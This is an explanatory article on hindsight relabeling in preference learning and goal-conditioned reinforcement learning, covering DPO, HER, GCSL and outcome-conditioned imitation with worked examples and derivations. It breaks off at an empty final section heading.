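# Relabeling the Context Instead of the Response in Preference Learning

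## What does it mean to change the request instead of the response?

Preference learning trains a model on judgements about which of its outputs are better. The model receives a request, such as a question, an instruction, an image caption or a goal for a robot, and produces a response, such as a text, a picture or a sequence of actions. In most training, the request stays fixed and developers look for better responses to it. A smaller family of methods keeps the response and changes the request. A poor answer to one question may be a good answer to another, so training can swap in the other question and count the answer as a success. Researchers call this hindsight relabeling, and it began in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Training can also pair a good answer with a question it does not fit, so that the model learns to tell the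 two questions apart. The rule, model or person that writes the new request is called the relabeler.

### Training on preference pairs

Take the request "Explain tides in under 50 words, without the word moon, ending with a question". It contains three constraints, meaning demands that someone can check separately. Suppose a model answers:

Gravity from bodies in space raises two bulges in Earth's oceans. As the planet turns, most coasts pass through both, so the sea rises and falls twice a day.

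The answer meets the first two constraints, since it has 29 words and avoids the word "moon", but it misses the third because it ends with a statement. A second answer adds "Have you ever watched it happen?" to the same text, making it 35 words long, and meets all three.

Developers could train on the second answer alone. A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ given the request $x$. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to raise this probability for good example responses, so it would not use the first answer.

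Preference training uses both. A preference pair consists of a request, a chosen response and a rejected one, written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with the small letters standing for win and lose. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two rewards fixes the probability of preferring one response to the other:

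$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

The older recipe has two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's responses, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. That frozen copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do the work of both stages. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model for a reward $r$ is

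$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words: start from the reference model's probabilities, scale up the responses with high reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. This normalising constant, the partition function, is a sum over every possible response to $x$, and even estimating it is expensive. DPO never needs it. Let $s^*(x,y)$ stand for $\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when the best model gives a response more probability than the reference model does. Solve the equation for the reward of each response and subtract:

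$$\begin{aligned}
r(x,y_w) &= \beta\, s^*(x,y_w) + \beta \log Z(x) \\
r(x,y_l) &= \beta\, s^*(x,y_l) + \beta \log Z(x) \\
r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) &= \beta\,\big[s^*(x,y_w) - s^*(x,y_l)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

$Z$ depends on the request and not on the response, so the same term stands in the first two lines and drops out of the third. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, so that $s^*$ becomes $s_\theta$, feed the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and take the negative logarithm. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

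$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both values of $s_\theta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the model then doubles the probability of the tides answer that ends with a question and halves that of the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the reference model inside the loss replaces the old drift penalty.

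The constant cancels only because both responses answer the same request. If a pair instead compares one response under two requests, the constants are $Z(x)$ and $Z(x')$, which need not be equal. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the request doesn't change any predicted preference. So a response-side comparison, a preference between two responses to one request, teaches the model how to rank responses to that request. It teaches the model about other requests only because the same parameters are used for all of them.

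### Four edits

The 29-word answer fails the original request but would satisfy at least three other versions of it. The 35-word answer satisfies the original, though editing the request can make that answer fail.

| Edit | Request that enters training | Response beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the unmet constraint | Explain tides in under 50 words, without the word moon | 29-word answer, now a success |
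| Reverse the unmet constraint | Explain tides in under 50 words, without the word moon, not ending with a question | 29-word answer, now a success |
| Write a new request that describes the response | Why does the sea rise and fall twice a day on most coasts? Answer in two sentences | 29-word answer, now a success |
| Alter a request that a good response met | Explain tides in under 50 words, without the word moon, ending with an exclamation mark | 35-word answer, now a mismatch |

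*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), a method that deletes from the instruction the constraints a response failed to meet. Code checks the constraints that can be tested mechanically, such as length, and a second language model judges the rest, such as style. The response gets a reward of 1 under the shortened instruction, which keeps the task and the constraints the response met. The original instruction also stays in the training data, with its reward of 0.

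A reversed constraint has to cover every way of breaking the original. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives "at least 200 words" as the opposite of "fewer than 200 words". In one of the paper's examples of a bad reversal, which is directly relevant to the tides request, a language model turned "must end with a question" into "must end with a statement" instead of "must not end with a question". A response that ends with an exclamation breaks both the original constraint and the bad reversal, so training would wrongly treat it as meeting the reversed constraint.

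Writing a new request from scratch suits long tasks that can't be broken into a list of constraints. *AgentHER* (2026) does this for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. A relabeling model reads a summary of what the agent achieved and writes a user prompt for which the agent's run would be "a PERFECT, SUCCESSFUL execution". It may imitate the original prompt's style but must not reuse the prompt itself. A second model then checks every claim in the new prompt against the record of the run.

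In text-to-image training, editing a caption can make it stop matching its image. In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) start with an accurately captioned image and have a language model change a detail in the caption, such as "inside" to "outside". They then train the image generator to prefer the true caption over the false one for that image. The image is the response and the captions are the requests, so this compares two requests for one response.

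How much an edit changes a request depends on which responses satisfy the request before and after. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts edited instructions by whether one set of acceptable responses contains the other, partly overlaps it or shares nothing with it. When an edit deletes a constraint, the new set contains the old one, so every answer that met the full tides request also meets the shorter one. Reversal gives sets that share nothing, so a perfect answer to the original request becomes wrong. A newly written request can have any of these relations to the old one, and usually nobody checks which.

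### Correcting the response, or improving the request first

The obvious alternative to changing the request is to correct the response. Adding a question to the 29-word response, for example, makes it satisfy the original request. Li and colleagues describe several methods that do this. In one, a stronger teacher model corrects a student model's first attempt; in another, a model searches through step-by-step corrections of its own response. The corrected and uncorrected responses then form a pair under the original request, so the training covers exactly what the user asked for. However, this requires a model that can write a correct response.

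Some methods edit a request without training on the edited version. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a model writes an instruction closely related to the original, along with a good answer to it. That answer is then used in training as the rejected response to the original instruction. For the tides request, the rejected response could be a clear account of ocean waves. The edited instruction is used to produce a plausible wrong answer, and training still compares two responses to the same original instruction.

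Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) do train on rewritten requests in *Instruction Quality Matters*, but they discard the old responses. The model in training answers an instruction twice, and a reward model scores both answers. If the lower score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the instruction on seven criteria, including clarity and answerability, and rewrites it. The model then answers the new version from scratch, and the cycle runs up to three times. Each response is therefore written for the request it is paired with, which is not true of any of the four edits above.

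Rewriting the instructions raised the model's win rate from 11.9% to 18.8% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4. Correcting the responses instead gave 11.8%, no better than the original data. These length-corrected figures are for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on 32,000 instructions.

This method changes which requests the model trains on. Human annotators compared 60 instructions before and after rewriting and found that 88.4% kept the core task, while 8.3% shifted to a different task or objective. "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" became a request for the typical length of needles used in veterinary procedures on monkeys' ears. A question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew became an instruction to hold a knife securely and chop carrots, onions and bell peppers. Lee and colleagues think such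 shifts may improve the data, and they may be right, but a model trained only on the repaired questions gets no training in answering the confused ones that people do ask.

### Why edit the request at all

The main reason is that successes are rare when a request is hard. Under the strictest reward, a response scores 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. If a model had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of ten constraints, it would meet all ten about 11% of the time. Zhang and colleagues sample six responses per instruction. At that success rate, all six would fail about half the time, leaving no success to learn from.

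Partial credit is the usual remedy, but the rejected response may still meet a constraint that the chosen one fails. For example, a third tides answer might run to 70 words, mention the moon and end with a question. It meets one constraint and the 29-word answer meets two, so a count makes the 29-word answer the chosen response. DPO then pushes the model away from the 70-word answer, even though the request demands a final question and only that answer has one. Huang and colleagues treat this as noise in the preference data and reverse constraints to remove it. Once the request forbids a final question, the 29-word answer does better on every constraint.

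They also measured how often a pair with a perfect chosen response occurs. They sampled five responses from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 5,000 queries.

| Method | Fewer than five constraints | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Use the sampled responses as they are | 59% | 23% |
| Have GPT-4o-mini revise the best response | 81% | 28% |
| Reverse the missed constraints | 100% | 100% |

The middle row shows how quickly correction becomes less effective as the number of constraints grows. The last row is true by construction if every reversal is sound. Annotators checked 500 reversals by hand and found that about 11% were either unacceptable or attempts to reverse a constraint that has no opposite.

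The other reason to change the request is that it takes less work, and for images the difference is large. Comparing image responses requires two pictures for one caption and a person to say which is better. Cheng Xian and colleagues add that these judgements mix up image quality, taste and fit to the caption, and that developers may have to collect them again when the underlying model changes. A language model can make a false caption with one small edit, without a human label.

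Training on a changed request doesn't guarantee that the model gets better at the original one. After deletion, the 29-word answer is a correct response to "Explain tides in under 50 words, without the word moon", but the pair doesn't show the model how to end with a question, as the original request required. Because the two requests differ by only four words, training that makes the answer more likely for the shortened request may well make it more likely for the original, where it is a failure. Zhang and colleagues concede that such samples "may not help models learn how to fully satisfy original instructions", but argue that they still teach something about part of the constraints. In robotics, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the related difficulty that the robot produced its actions while following a different instruction, so the training update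 has to correct for the mismatch. Each method therefore needs to be checked for what it teaches the model about the original request.

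## How did relabeling goals begin in reinforcement learning?

In the early 1990s, researchers often trained a reinforcement learning agent to reach one fixed goal. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, looked instead at goals that change, as they do for a delivery robot. The paper's algorithm, DG-learning (for "distance to goal"), keeps a table. Each entry $DG(s,a,g)$ estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from situation $s$ to goal $g$ if it starts with action $a$ and then acts as well as it can. If action $a$ leads to situation $s'$, the entry moves toward one step plus the best estimate from there:

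$$DG(s,a,g) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,DG(s,a,g) + \alpha\,\big(1 + \min_{a'} DG(s',a',g)\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves.

The goal $g$ may influence the agent's choice of $a$, but it doesn't affect where $a$ leads. If a robot on its way to the mail room turns left and ends up outside the kitchen, it can use that step to update its estimates for the kitchen and every other place in the building. Kaelbling named this all-goals updating and reported in a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, that it handled changing goals with about a tenth of the data that Q-learning, the standard method, required.

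Kaelbling pointed out that the extra updates don't speed up learning for the goal the agent is currently pursuing. Each goal has its own entries in the table, so learning about the kitchen doesn't change the estimates for the mail room. The updates help when someone later sends the robot to the kitchen.

All-goals updating also takes a lot of computation and memory. Each step needs one update per possible goal, and the table grows with the square of the number of situations. A robot arm that can put a box down anywhere has infinitely many possible goals, so updating all of them one by one is impossible.

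### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, kept the idea but replaced the table with a neural network and the full list of goals with a few well-chosen ones. Their method, HER, deals with sparse rewards. The agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches its goal, so if it never does, a near miss gets the same rewards as a hopeless attempt. They give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

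The network estimates a value function $Q(s,a,g)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. Training repeats five steps:

1. Give the agent a goal $g$ and let it act, with some random actions so that it explores.
2. Store every transition, meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state, together with $g$. The store is called the replay buffer.
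3. Choose a substitute goal $g'$ that the agent did reach, in the simplest case the final state of the episode.
4. Recompute the reward of each transition as if $g'$ had been the goal, and store this second copy too.
5. Draw a random sample from the buffer, which now holds both versions, and update the value function.

The agent chose its actions for $g$, and would probably have acted differently for $g'$. HER therefore needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn the value of one way of acting from data that a different way of acting produced. Q-learning is off-policy. It moves $Q(s,a,g')$ toward

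$$r(s,a,g') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g')$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. This target depends on where the action led and on the best action from there. It doesn't depend on why the agent took the action.

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduce the method with a toy task. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular row. Suppose the agent starts at 000 with a goal of 110, and flips the third bit, then the first, then the third again.

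| Step | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward if the goal is 110 | Reward if the goal is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | third | 001 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 001 | first | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 101 | third | 100 | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, all three rewards are the same. Under the goal 100, the last step succeeds, which also affects the value of the earlier steps. If we assume for simplicity that later rewards count in full and that an episode ends when it reaches its goal, then for this goal, flipping the third bit in 101 is worth 0, flipping the first bit in 001 is worth −1, and flipping the third bit in 000 is worth −2.

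The first and third flips cancel out, so the agent took a detour. Flipping only the first bit leads straight from 000 to 100. Once the agent tries that flip, it will learn that the flip is worth 0 and prefer it to the one worth −2. Imitating the relabeled episode would copy the detour, whereas Q-learning corrects it. However, Q-learning does not correct the bias that can arise when chance helped decide which goal the agent reached.

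The relabeled episode contains no route to 110, so it would add nothing to the entries for that goal in Kaelbling's table. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every goal, so it can learn the general rule of flipping a bit where the state and the goal differ. The last step of the relabeled episode is an example of that rule. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that a powerful enough network can in this way learn to reach a goal that never came up in training.

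Random flipping soon finds any of the eight states that three bits allow, but 40 bits allow more than a trillion. A Deep Q-Network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, could solve the task for up to 13 bits without HER and easily for up to 50 bits with it.

### Robot arms and the choice of substitute goal

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box to a target on a table. In the sliding task, it had to hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In the pick-and-place task, it had to lift a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

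Without HER, the learning algorithm solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting new states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With HER and the best choice of substitute goals, the algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly, although half of the pick-and-place training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. On a real robot, the pick-and-place policy (the trained rule for choosing actions) succeeded in two of five trials. It succeeded in all five after retraining with small errors added to the observations.

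Andrychowicz and colleagues tested whether relabeling helps an agent reach its original goal by giving it the same goal in every episode. Substitute goals were therefore useful only if they helped the agent reach that one. HER still did much better than training without it. Learning was faster when the episodes had varied goals, so the researchers recommend training on varied goals even when only one matters.

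They also tried rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal. Neither version of the algorithm solved any of the tasks with these distance-based rewards. Such rewards penalize the agent for moving the box the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

HER works only if developers can compute the reward for a goal the agent wasn't pursuing. For the robot arm, the reward is 0 if the object is close enough to the goal and −1 if it isn't, so code can compute it from the stored states for any goal position. Developers also need a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies, which here is the object's position. If a person had to judge each attempt, they would have to judge it again for every substitute goal.

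The original transitions stay in the buffer because the agent will have to pursue goals like the original ones again. Early in training, the substitute goals are those an unskilled agent can reach, so many lie close to where the box started. They get harder as the agent improves, which Andrychowicz and colleagues call an implicit curriculum. The original transitions keep the harder goals in the training data, along with examples of actions that fail to reach them.

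How many substitutes to add, and which ones, turned out to matter. The team compared four strategies, with $k$ relabeled copies for each original transition in all but the first:

| Strategy | Substitute goals |
|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the episode |
| Future | $k$ random states that came later in the same episode than the transition |
| Episode | $k$ random states from the same episode |
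| Random | $k$ random states from the whole of training so far |

Every strategy except random solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Only the future strategy did so for sliding, and it worked best with $k$ at 4 or 8. Performance fell at higher values, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed to the shrinking share of transitions that kept their original goals, which is one in nine at $k=8$.

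### For which task is a trajectory good evidence?

When goals are places, the final state of an episode can serve as the substitute goal. This doesn't work when a robot has to reach a point while saving energy and avoiding an obstacle, and the weight on each objective varies from task to task. Every trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in an episode, earns some reward on every such task, so there is no single task that it achieved. In February 2020, two teams turned to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring from behaviour which reward it was meant to maximize.

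Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, look for a task for which a trajectory could serve as a demonstration. They draw candidate tasks at random, compute the share of recent trajectories that the new trajectory outperforms on each task, and relabel the trajectory with the task on which that share is highest. If a robot takes a curved path to a point, their method moves the imagined obstacle inside the curve, so that going around it was correct. HER changes only the goal position and leaves the obstacle in place. On five simulated control tasks, their method reached better final performance than the alternatives tested, sometimes with 20% as much experience.

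Choosing the task that gives a trajectory the most reward would be easier, but it fails when tasks have different reward scales. Li and colleagues give the example of a task whose reward is always one point higher than the highest reward from any other task. Every trajectory would be assigned to that task, whatever the robot had done.

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derived a formula that corrects for this. They assume that an agent pursuing task $\psi$ produces trajectory $\tau$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward $R_\psi(\tau)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that $\psi$ was the task, given the trajectory:

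$$p(\psi \mid \tau) \;\propto\; p(\psi)\, e^{\,R_\psi(\tau) - \log Z(\psi)}$$

Here $p(\psi)$ is the prior probability of the task. The partition function $Z(\psi)$ sums $e^{R_\psi}$ over all possible trajectories, weighted by how likely the environment is to produce them. It is large for tasks where high rewards are easy to get.

A small example with invented numbers shows what $Z$ does. A robot has two equally common tasks, staying upright and turning a knob. Only two trajectories are possible, and both are equally likely under the environment's dynamics.

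| | Reward for staying upright | Reward for turning the knob |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stands still | 10 | 1 |
| Robot turns the knob and sways | 8 | 3 |
| $\log Z$ | 10.13 | 3.13 |

Without $Z$, the formula compares the raw rewards. It assigns the first trajectory to staying upright with 99.99% probability, and the second with 99.3%. The agent would get almost no data about the knob, even from the trajectory in which the robot turned it. Subtracting $\log Z$ changes the second trajectory's scores to −2.13 for staying upright and −0.13 for the knob. The formula then assigns that trajectory to the knob task with 88% probability, and the first trajectory to staying upright with the same probability.

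The same kind of constant cancels in DPO, but it has to stay here because the formula compares two requests for one response.

HER's simplest strategy is a special case of the formula. If a task gives a reward of 0 for ending at its goal and minus infinity for ending anywhere else, the only goal with a probability above zero is the state where the trajectory ended.

Eysenbach and colleagues estimate $Z$ by averaging over a batch of stored experience. To test whether $Z$ mattered, they added a constant to the reward of one task for a simulated running robot. Without $Z$, that task received a disproportionate share of the data and performance dropped sharply. With $Z$, the constant made no difference, because it raises $R$ and $\log Z$ by the same amount. On six goal-reaching tasks, their method learned at least as fast as every other relabeling method they tried. On some of these tasks, relabeling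 with the final state did worse than picking a goal at random.

They also prove that relabeling by this formula never moves the data further from the ideal mix of tasks and trajectories, because the formula picks the best possible labeling and the original labels are one of the options. But the proof covers all tasks together, so it doesn't guarantee progress on the particular task the agent was given.

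When the list of goals is finite, developers can avoid choosing among them by returning to Kaelbling's idea of updating them all. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) made this practical with a network that outputs the values for every goal in one pass. With 512 goals in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting, training ran only 34% slower than with a single goal and 264 times faster than relabeling with each goal in turn.

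Their network did well on hard goals but could underperform on easy ones, since it has to divide its capacity among all 512 goals. Matthews and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary network that takes one goal as input. If the agent crafts a diamond pickaxe while pursuing another goal, the first network learns roughly how to do it. When the agent is later told to craft one, that is sometimes enough for it to succeed, and the second network can then learn from a success on the goal that was requested.

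### Goals in words

A goal can also be a sentence. "Go to the torch" covers every state in which the agent stands next to a torch, and the words "blue torch" appear in many instructions. But no simple rule turns a state into a sentence, so a person or a program has to write the sentence used for relabeling.

In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) used a program that read the internal state of a 3D game. If the agent was told to go to the armor but reached a blue torch, the program supplied the goal "Go to blue torch" and a reward of 1. The team found that these relabeled successes alone were not enough, so a second program supplied goals the agent had missed, with a negative reward.

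They also compared agents that read the words with one that received each instruction as an arbitrary code. On single instructions, the agent with codes did just as well. On instructions that joined two tasks with "and", it did worse, succeeding only 24% of the time. This suggests that shared words help a relabeled success carry over to other instructions, including the one the agent originally failed.

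*HIGhER* (Hindsight Generation for Experience Replay; Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) learns to write the instructions itself instead of relying on the all-knowing program. When an agent succeeds, its instruction correctly describes what it did, so HIGhER uses successful episodes to train a second network to produce the instruction from the final state. When the agent fails, this network writes an instruction for the state the agent reached, and HIGhER adds the episode to the buffer a second time as a success.

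The test took place in a room from BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds for instruction following. The room holds ten objects, each with a shade, size, color and type, and a typical instruction is "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The agent sees only the part of the room in front of it and gets a reward only for picking up a matching object. The episode also ends if the agent picks up a wrong object or runs out of its 40 steps.

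A DQN without relabeling succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps. With a perfect relabeler, it soon reached 40%. HIGhER started to relabel after 1,000 successes, when its instructions were right less than a fifth of the time. The agent's success rate began to climb immediately and nearly matched the rate with the perfect relabeler. As the agent succeeded more often, the second network had more pairs to learn from, and its accuracy rose to 78%.

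Surprisingly, even such an inaccurate relabeler helped. Cideron and colleagues investigated this by deliberately corrupting the perfect relabeler. When each of the four attributes had a 50% chance of being changed, only about 6% of the instructions were fully correct, yet the agent did 80% as well as it did with perfect instructions. This may be partly because fewer than two attributes, on average, are enough to single out an object in the room, so a partly wrong instruction can still point to the right one.

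HIGhER can't write instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the red ball or the blue key". It also needs some successes before it can start, while HER can learn from failures alone. Researchers have since used pretrained models, including large language models, to write the instructions. These models can describe an episode without having seen the agent succeed. According to *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, most of this later work relabels existing datasets so that a robot can follow a wider range of instructions. The method in that paper addresses HER's original problem, a task that the robot can't yet do. It relabels the robot's own failures at the task so that what the robot learns from them carries over to that task.

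## When does a relabeled success teach the wrong lesson about the original goal?

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) feeds relabeled episodes to Q-learning, which can learn to reject a detour. A simpler approach, outcome-conditioned imitation, uses supervised learning to copy the actions. It presents the outcome that past behaviour achieved as the request, and trains the model to act the same way whenever it gets that request. This works for text too, since a failed answer can be paired with a question it does answer to make an ordinary training example.

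### Copying whatever reached a goal

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta et al., 2019) gave the method a standard form, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). In each round, the agent receives a goal and acts for $T$ steps. GCSL then treats every later state as a goal that the earlier actions reached. If the agent took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and was in state $s_{t+h}$ after $h$ steps, then $a_t$ becomes the target action in $s_t$ for reaching $s_{t+h}$ in $h$ steps. An episode of 50 steps yields 1,225 such examples. The policy trains on all of these and the examples from earlier rounds before the next round begins.

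Ghosh and colleagues measure success by $J(\pi)$, the probability that the agent is at the requested goal when the episode ends. Speed doesn't count, so an episode with a detour is still a perfect demonstration of how to reach its final state. On most of five simulated tasks, such as pushing an object with a robot arm, GCSL matched or outperformed a newer reinforcement learning algorithm combined with HER.

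They also prove two theorems. One gives a lower bound on success:

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 + C$$

$J_{\text{GCSL}}$ is the expected log-probability of the relabeled actions, $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data, and $C$ is a constant. Imitation raises this lower bound on $J$, but $J$ itself may not rise. The penalty also grows quickly. With 50 steps, a shift of one percentage point in the action probabilities makes the penalty 0.98, and $J$ can't exceed 1.

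Part of the looseness in the guarantee comes from relabeling. Ghosh and colleagues show that this part disappears if no episodes need relabeling or if the relabeled episodes resemble those that reached their goals. The guarantee is therefore likely to be weakest for agents that mostly fail, which are the ones relabeling is supposed to help.

The other theorem is stronger but assumes a deterministic environment, in which an action in a given state always has the same result. It also assumes that the policy that collects the data gives every action a nonzero probability. Then a perfect imitator is an optimal policy. If a policy is within $\epsilon$ of the perfect imitator for every state and goal, its success probability is less than $\epsilon T$ below the best possible.

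### A safe action and a gamble

A small invented example shows what can happen without determinism. An agent makes a single decision. The safe action reaches goal A with probability 0.6 and otherwise reaches nothing. The gamble reaches A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. The agent already has the best policy, which is to play safe when asked for A and to gamble when asked for B. Users ask for each goal 100 times, with these results on average:

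| Request | Action | Ends at A | Ends at B | Ends at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B | Gamble | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Relabeling produces 90 examples for A, of which 60 show the safe action and 30 show the gamble. A model that imitates them will choose the safe action two times in three when asked for A. Its success rate at A becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.3 = 0.50$, down from 0.60. Every label is correct, and a larger dataset wouldn't help because the proportions would stay the same.

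Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the loss by splitting outcome-conditioned imitation into two steps. The averaging step merges the policies for all requests into a single policy $\beta(a \mid s)$, which ignores the request. The improvement step then reweights that average for each outcome $e$:

$$\pi(a \mid s, e) \;\propto\; Q^{\beta}(s,a,e)\;\beta(a \mid s)$$

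Here $Q^\beta(s,a,e)$ measures how well action $a$ leads to outcome $e$ if the agent follows the average policy afterwards. In the example, the average policy plays safe half the time and would reach A in 45% of attempts. Reweighting raises this to 50%, but the agent's own policy for A had a success rate of 60%.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that outcome-conditioned imitation can produce a worse policy than the one it started from, and that repeating it can make the policy worse each time. Their counterexample also has a single decision and two tasks, and one round of imitation lowers the reward by 13%.

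The damage depends on what else people ask for. If they asked for B nine times as often as for A, the examples for A would include 60 safe actions and 270 gambles, and success at A would fall to about 0.35. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the same imbalance in a navigation task where the agent had to reach one of two goals nine times as often as the other. With imitation, the agent learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one.

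Pooling can also help when different requests call for similar actions, because it gives the model more examples of them. It does harm when requests share a state but call for different actions there, because the model averages those actions. If the requests lead the agent through different states, this averaging doesn't occur.

Training on episodes from a single request removes the averaging step. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successes then never lowers the success rate. The relative gain depends on how much the actions' success rates differ. For a single decision, it equals the square of the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. An agent that picks the safe action or the gamble at random has a mean success rate at A of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The relative gain is $(0.15/0.45)^2$, or one ninth, which raises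 the success rate to 0.50.

When actions are almost equally good, imitating the successful ones improves the policy very little. In Russo's example, two options succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and imitating the successes raises the overall success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Developers can at least see this failure, because the policy barely changes.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeating success conditioning leads to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

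The table shows success at A over several rounds of training, each on fresh data. In the middle column, the agent starts with the best policy and trains on episodes from both requests. In the right-hand column, it starts by choosing at random and trains only on episodes in which someone asked for A.

| Round | Episodes from both requests | Episodes from requests for A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.45 |
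| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With pooled data, the agent ends up gambling every time. Keeping the old data, as GCSL does, slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

### Undoing the average

If the agent trains on one request at a time, a failure at one goal can no longer teach another. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore keep the pooled data and divide out the average. They train a second model, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, to imitate all the actions without seeing any request. The new policy is

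$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s,e) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s,e) \times \frac{\pi(a \mid s,e)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}$$

where $\beta(a \mid s,e)$ is the policy that collected the data for request $e$. When the agent in the example gets request A, the ratio is 4/3 for the safe action and 2/3 for the gamble. The old policy for A never gambled, so the new one doesn't either, and success stays at 0.60.

This alone doesn't guarantee convergence in longer tasks, because the ratio still reflects what happens when the average policy takes the later actions. The proof also requires discarding relabeled episodes that the policy for the achieved goal would have been much more or less likely to produce. If the two probabilities may differ by a fraction $\epsilon$, the final policy's return is within $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best possible, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$,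 the multiplier on $\epsilon$ is 19,800, while the best possible return is 1. The bound is therefore uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00005, which would rule out most relabeling. Eysenbach and colleagues skip the filter in their main experiments.

On the tasks from the GCSL paper, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%. The gain was 149% when 95% of the recorded actions were deliberately poor choices, and 62% when the goals came from a skewed distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the original benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. The correction requires a second model, and the agent has to sample many candidate actions and reweight them before each choice.

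Another idea is to learn from both the relabeled success and the original failure. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) does this, pointing out that GCSL treats a relabeled episode only as a success and ignores the evidence that its actions missed the original goal. But this evidence can mislead when the agent has tried only one action for a goal. In the safe-or-gamble example, the agent never gambled when asked for A, so all 40 failures on those requests come from the safe action. Penalizing those failures alone would discourage the safe action, even though it is the better choice.

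### When luck decides the outcome

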